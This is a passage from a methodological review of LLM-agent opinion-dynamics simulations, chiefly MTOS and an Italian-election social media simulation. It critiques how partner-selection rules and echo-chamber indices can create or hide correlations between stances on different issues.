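No published experiment appears to report how stances on different issues correlate among LLM agents that choose their partners. Fadel et al. and Djurdjevac Conrad et al. used several topics, but only one per discussion. *MTOS* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In its simulator (Multi-topic Opinion Simulation), an agent's stances on all topics together help determine whom it talks to.

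### One round in MTOS

The main runs had 50 agents on Qwen-2.5 7B and lasted 30 rounds. Each agent had an age, a gender, a personality and a stance on every topic, from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for). Zuo and colleagues don't state how many topics there were, though their example of a prompt lists three. The agents belonged to a scale-free network, with a few highly connected members, and each round had four steps:

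1. **Partner.** In one version, the program averages each agent's stances over all topics and lets two neighbours talk if their averages differ by at most 0.1. In the other, the LLM reads a neighbour's personal details and its stance on every topic, then answers yes or no.
2. **Topic.** The LLM recommends a topic to each agent, based on its profile and memory, how popular the topic is, and how tired of it the agent should be.
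3. **Conversation.** The two agents exchange opinions on one topic. A short-term memory condenses what an agent hears about all topics during the round, and a long-term memory keeps its history.
4. **Update.** The agent revises its stance on the topic, and a decay rule pulls the stance towards neutral.

An agent's tiredness with a topic is (e^(bs) − 1)/(e^b − 1), where s is the share of its past conversations that were about the topic and b is 5. Tiredness is only 0.08 when the topic took up half of those conversations but 0.60 when it took up nine-tenths, so an agent can favour one topic for a long time before tiredness discourages it.

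The decay rule is

v(t + 1) = v(t) e^(−λ|v(t)|), with λ = 0.01.

If the program applies it in every round, a stance of 2 falls to about 1.25 by round 30, even without any conversation. It acts on each topic separately, so it can't link independent stances, but the memory can link them because an agent may use an argument it heard about one topic when it reconsiders another.

Agents have a choice only in the version with yes-or-no answers, because the other imposes homophily by formula. But in both versions, unlike in most experiments on LLM agents, agreement on one topic can affect whom an agent hears from on another. Borah and colleagues found that political agreement had such an effect on a puzzle, though in individual choices rather than in a population whose stances could change.

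### Agents that agree only on average

An agent at (2, −2) and one at (−2, 2) both have an average stance of 0, so the program treats them as identical, although they disagree as strongly as possible on both topics. If stances on two topics are independent and evenly spread over the five whole numbers from −2 to 2, about 14 per cent of an agent's neighbours have the same average as the agent. Of those, 71 per cent disagree with it on both topics.

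The averages rule comes from De Pasquale and Valcher (2022), in *Multi-dimensional extensions of the Hegselmann-Krause model*. They intended it for related topics, on which a person's opinions are unlikely to be far apart. For topics that may be unrelated, they describe a rule like Tan and Cheong's stricter one, which requires agents to be close on every topic. *Vector Opinion Dynamics in a Bounded Confidence Consensus Model* raises the same problem, using the example of people who agree about football but disagree about politics. Zuo and colleagues used the averages rule for unrelated and even opposed topics.

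A practical advantage of using averages is that agents run out of partners less quickly as topics are added. With four topics and the same evenly spread stances, about 10 per cent of neighbours would pass a test on averages, but only 0.16 per cent would pass a topic-by-topic test with a threshold of 0.1.

More seriously, the averages rule can produce sorting by itself. Take 100 agents with 25 in each combination of stances on A and B, coded as +1 and −1, so that the correlation is 0. De Pasquale and Valcher prove that once agents' averages have settled into clusters, the members of each cluster adopt the cluster's mean opinion on every topic. Here all 50 agents with mixed stances average 0, so they listen to one another and end up neutral on both topics. The agents that are for both or against both listen only to agents with the same stances, so their opinions don't change. This leaves 25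 agents at (1, 1), 50 at (0, 0) and 25 at (−1, −1), and the correlation is now 1.

If the researchers reword B from "ban" to "permit", the same agents sort the other way. Those that were for both A and B or against both now have mixed stances and merge at neutral, while the others stay apart. Measured in the original wording, the correlation is −1. Under a rule based on the distance between two agents' lists of stances, with a threshold below 2, none of the four groups would influence another, and the correlation would stay at 0 whatever the wording.

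LLM agents don't simply average what they hear, so this effect may be weaker in MTOS than in the equations. Still, anyone who found a correlation under the averages rule would have to repeat the run with one topic reworded to tell whether the agents or the coding produced it.

### Less disagreement in every version

Zuo and colleagues compared MTOS with the single-topic simulator from *Decoding Echo Chambers* and with versions of MTOS with some parts removed. These runs used unrelated topics. The table shows how three measures changed from the start to the end of the runs. Disagreement between neighbours is half the average squared difference between their stances. Neighbour correlation is the correlation between an agent's stance on a topic and its neighbours' average stance on that topic.

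| Version | Variance of stances | Disagreement between neighbours | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single topic | −1.57 | −1.91 | +0.60 |
| MTOS, partners by average stance | −1.19 | −1.58 | +0.48 |
| MTOS, partners by LLM judgement | −1.13 | −1.33 | +0.49 |
| MTOS without decay | −1.49 | −1.72 | +0.56 |
| MTOS without topic choice | −1.99 | −2.18 | +0.16 |
| MTOS without all three mechanisms | −2.16 | −2.42 | +0.13 |

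The variance fell in every version, so none of these populations became more polarised. The echo chamber that Zuo and colleagues describe is mostly growing agreement. They do not give the starting variance, but it must have been at least 2.16 in the last row. Stances spread evenly over the five whole numbers have a variance of 2, so that population may have lost nearly all its disagreement.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that several unrelated topics weaken echo chambers by dividing agents' attention. A simpler explanation is that agents with more topics have fewer conversations about each. If all versions began with the same stances and every conversation about a topic removed the same fraction of the remaining variance, agents that split their time between two topics would lose between 0.88 and 1.03 of variance, depending on the starting value, in the time that single-topic agents lose 1.57.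 MTOS agents lost 1.19, so fewer conversations would be more than enough to account for the difference. Comparing agents after equal numbers of conversations per topic would show whether unrelated topics do more than delay agreement.

The ablations (runs with parts removed) provide little evidence about partner choice, because no version removed it alone. Replacing averages with the LLM's judgement hardly changed the loss of variance. Removing topic choice changed it much more, and removing the partner rule and decay as well added only 0.16 to the loss.

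Decay should reduce variance according to its formula, yet the variance fell more without it. Perhaps in practice decay damped the agents' responses to each other, since Zuo and colleagues describe it as regulating the size and speed of updates. The difference could also be due to chance, because they list a single random seed and report no repeated runs.

They also used a second neighbour index, the share of neighbours whose stances are within 0.1 of the agent's own. By this index, the full simulator had much weaker echo chambers than the stripped-down versions, but in the last column of the table it had stronger ones than the two versions without topic choice. The two measures conflict because of general agreement. When everyone holds nearly the same stance, almost all neighbours are within 0.1, but they have few differences from other agents to share.

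### Topics that support or oppose each other

For their central result, Zuo and colleagues paired a main topic with a second topic that was strongly or weakly aligned with it in values, strongly or weakly opposed to it, or unrelated. Aligned topics strengthened echo chambers, most of all when the alignment was strong, while opposed and unrelated topics weakened them.

The relation between the topics was part of the design, like the overlap in the model by Baumann and colleagues. The experiment can therefore show how a given relation affects discussion, but not whether partner choice can link stances on unrelated topics.

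The outcome was the echo chamber index, which averages 1 − |difference|/4 over an agent's neighbours, one topic at a time. It is 1 if all neighbours agree and 0 if they are all at opposite extremes. Its value also depends on who counts as a neighbour. Zuo and colleagues use one symbol both for the neighbours who pass the partner test and for the neighbours in the index, so the index may cover all of an agent's links or only its eligible partners. The two readings can give very different results, as a few imaginary populations with random links show:

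| Population | Index over all links | Index over partners eligible by average | Correlation between topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| Half at (2, 2), half at (−2, −2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at (2, −2), half at (−2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A quarter in each combination of 2 and −2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The index over all links is the same for the two perfectly sorted populations and the unsorted one. It therefore can't be used to tell a population divided on two unrelated topics from one divided along a single ideological line, a distinction that Di Ciocco and colleagues draw.

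When the index is calculated over eligible partners, the second and third rows reproduce the main result by arithmetic. If agents match their stances to how the topics relate, aligned topics produce camps with different averages, which the rule keeps apart. Opposed topics produce camps with the same average, so each agent's eligible partners include its opponents and the index falls. Rewording the second topic would turn one case into the other. But the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues report that the relation between topics also mattered when the LLM judged partners from their separate stances.

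Agents might also reconcile their stances without their partners' influence. The program assigned stances at random, so some agents presumably started out strongly for one proposal and strongly against another that rests on the same values. An LLM may revise such a combination when it next processes either topic. Zuo and colleagues did not run the agents without peers, which could have ruled this out.

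Nobody can calculate the correlation between topics from the published results, which include population averages and one example agent's history but not the agents' individual stances. There are no links to data or code. The correlation between neighbours' stances can't be used instead, because neighbours can agree on every topic even when the topics are uncorrelated. For example, in a network of four tight groups, topic A could divide groups 1 and 2 from groups 3 and 4, while topic B divides groups 1 and 3 from groups 2 and 4. The simulator must keep every agent's stances to match partners, so saving those from the first and last rounds would have been enough to calculate the correlation between topics.

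### A population that starts out sorted

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) also gave agents several stances at once. Their 100 agents discussed four issues from the 2022 Italian election for 21 simulated days and could follow and unfollow one another. Composta and colleagues ran each combination of two Llama models, two starting networks (empty or fully connected) and two ways of selecting posts ten times.

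Each agent belonged to a political coalition and started with that coalition's stances:

| Coalition | Civil rights | Immigration | Nuclear energy | Citizens' income (a benefit for the poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-Left | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Five Star Movement | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Third Pole | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

If the four coalitions were equally large, the correlations between issues would have an average size of 0.86 before any agent posted. The Right was the largest coalition, but this changes the figure little. This is an extreme case of persona-induced correlation, and homophily could add almost nothing to it. The prompts also reminded agents of their coalition's principles before every action.

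Composta and colleagues did not report how these correlations changed. They found that stances drifted towards neutral with both models and under all the other settings, but the drift was uneven, which can weaken sorting. In one setup, the Right and the Third Pole moved towards neutral on nuclear energy, while on civil rights only the Third Pole moved, towards full approval. If both coalitions had fully reached these positions and nothing else had changed, the correlation between the two issues would have weakened from −0.88 to −0.58, again assuming coalitions of equal size.

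It is also unclear how much the agents preferred their own side. Composta and colleagues measured the share of replies that stayed within each of four coalitions and correlated these shares with those on the real Twitter. With the smaller model, the median correlation was 0.85 when agents mainly saw popular posts from accounts they followed and 0.6 when they saw random posts. But with only four coalitions, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91 per cent of the correlations across all the runs were not significant. Coalition size could explain some of the match, since even random replies would stay inside the largest coalition most often. Agents almost never unfollowed anyone, so their networks could hardly adapt when stances changed.

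Unlike Zuo and colleagues, Composta and colleagues published their code and prompts, so researchers could shuffle the starting stances among the agents separately for each issue, remove the coalitions from the prompts, and see whether any correlation between issues returns. They would also need to collect each stance separately, because with the original prompt an agent updates its stances on all the topics it discussed that day in a single answer.

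### Topics that change and traits on a grid

In *SPARK*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues simulate agents whose conversation topics change along with their stances. This is closer to how people argue online, but it makes sorting harder to measure, because the measurement requires every agent's stances on the same issues throughout the simulation.

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes three more runs of Axelrod's model with 100 LLM agents and five features. The share of neighbouring pairs that agreed on at least three features rose from 12 to 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Random traits would give about 6 per cent, so either the starting profiles were not fully random or the first round had already made neighbours more alike. The reported similarity scores, like the measures in the earlier LLM runs of the model, can't show whether sorting occurred.
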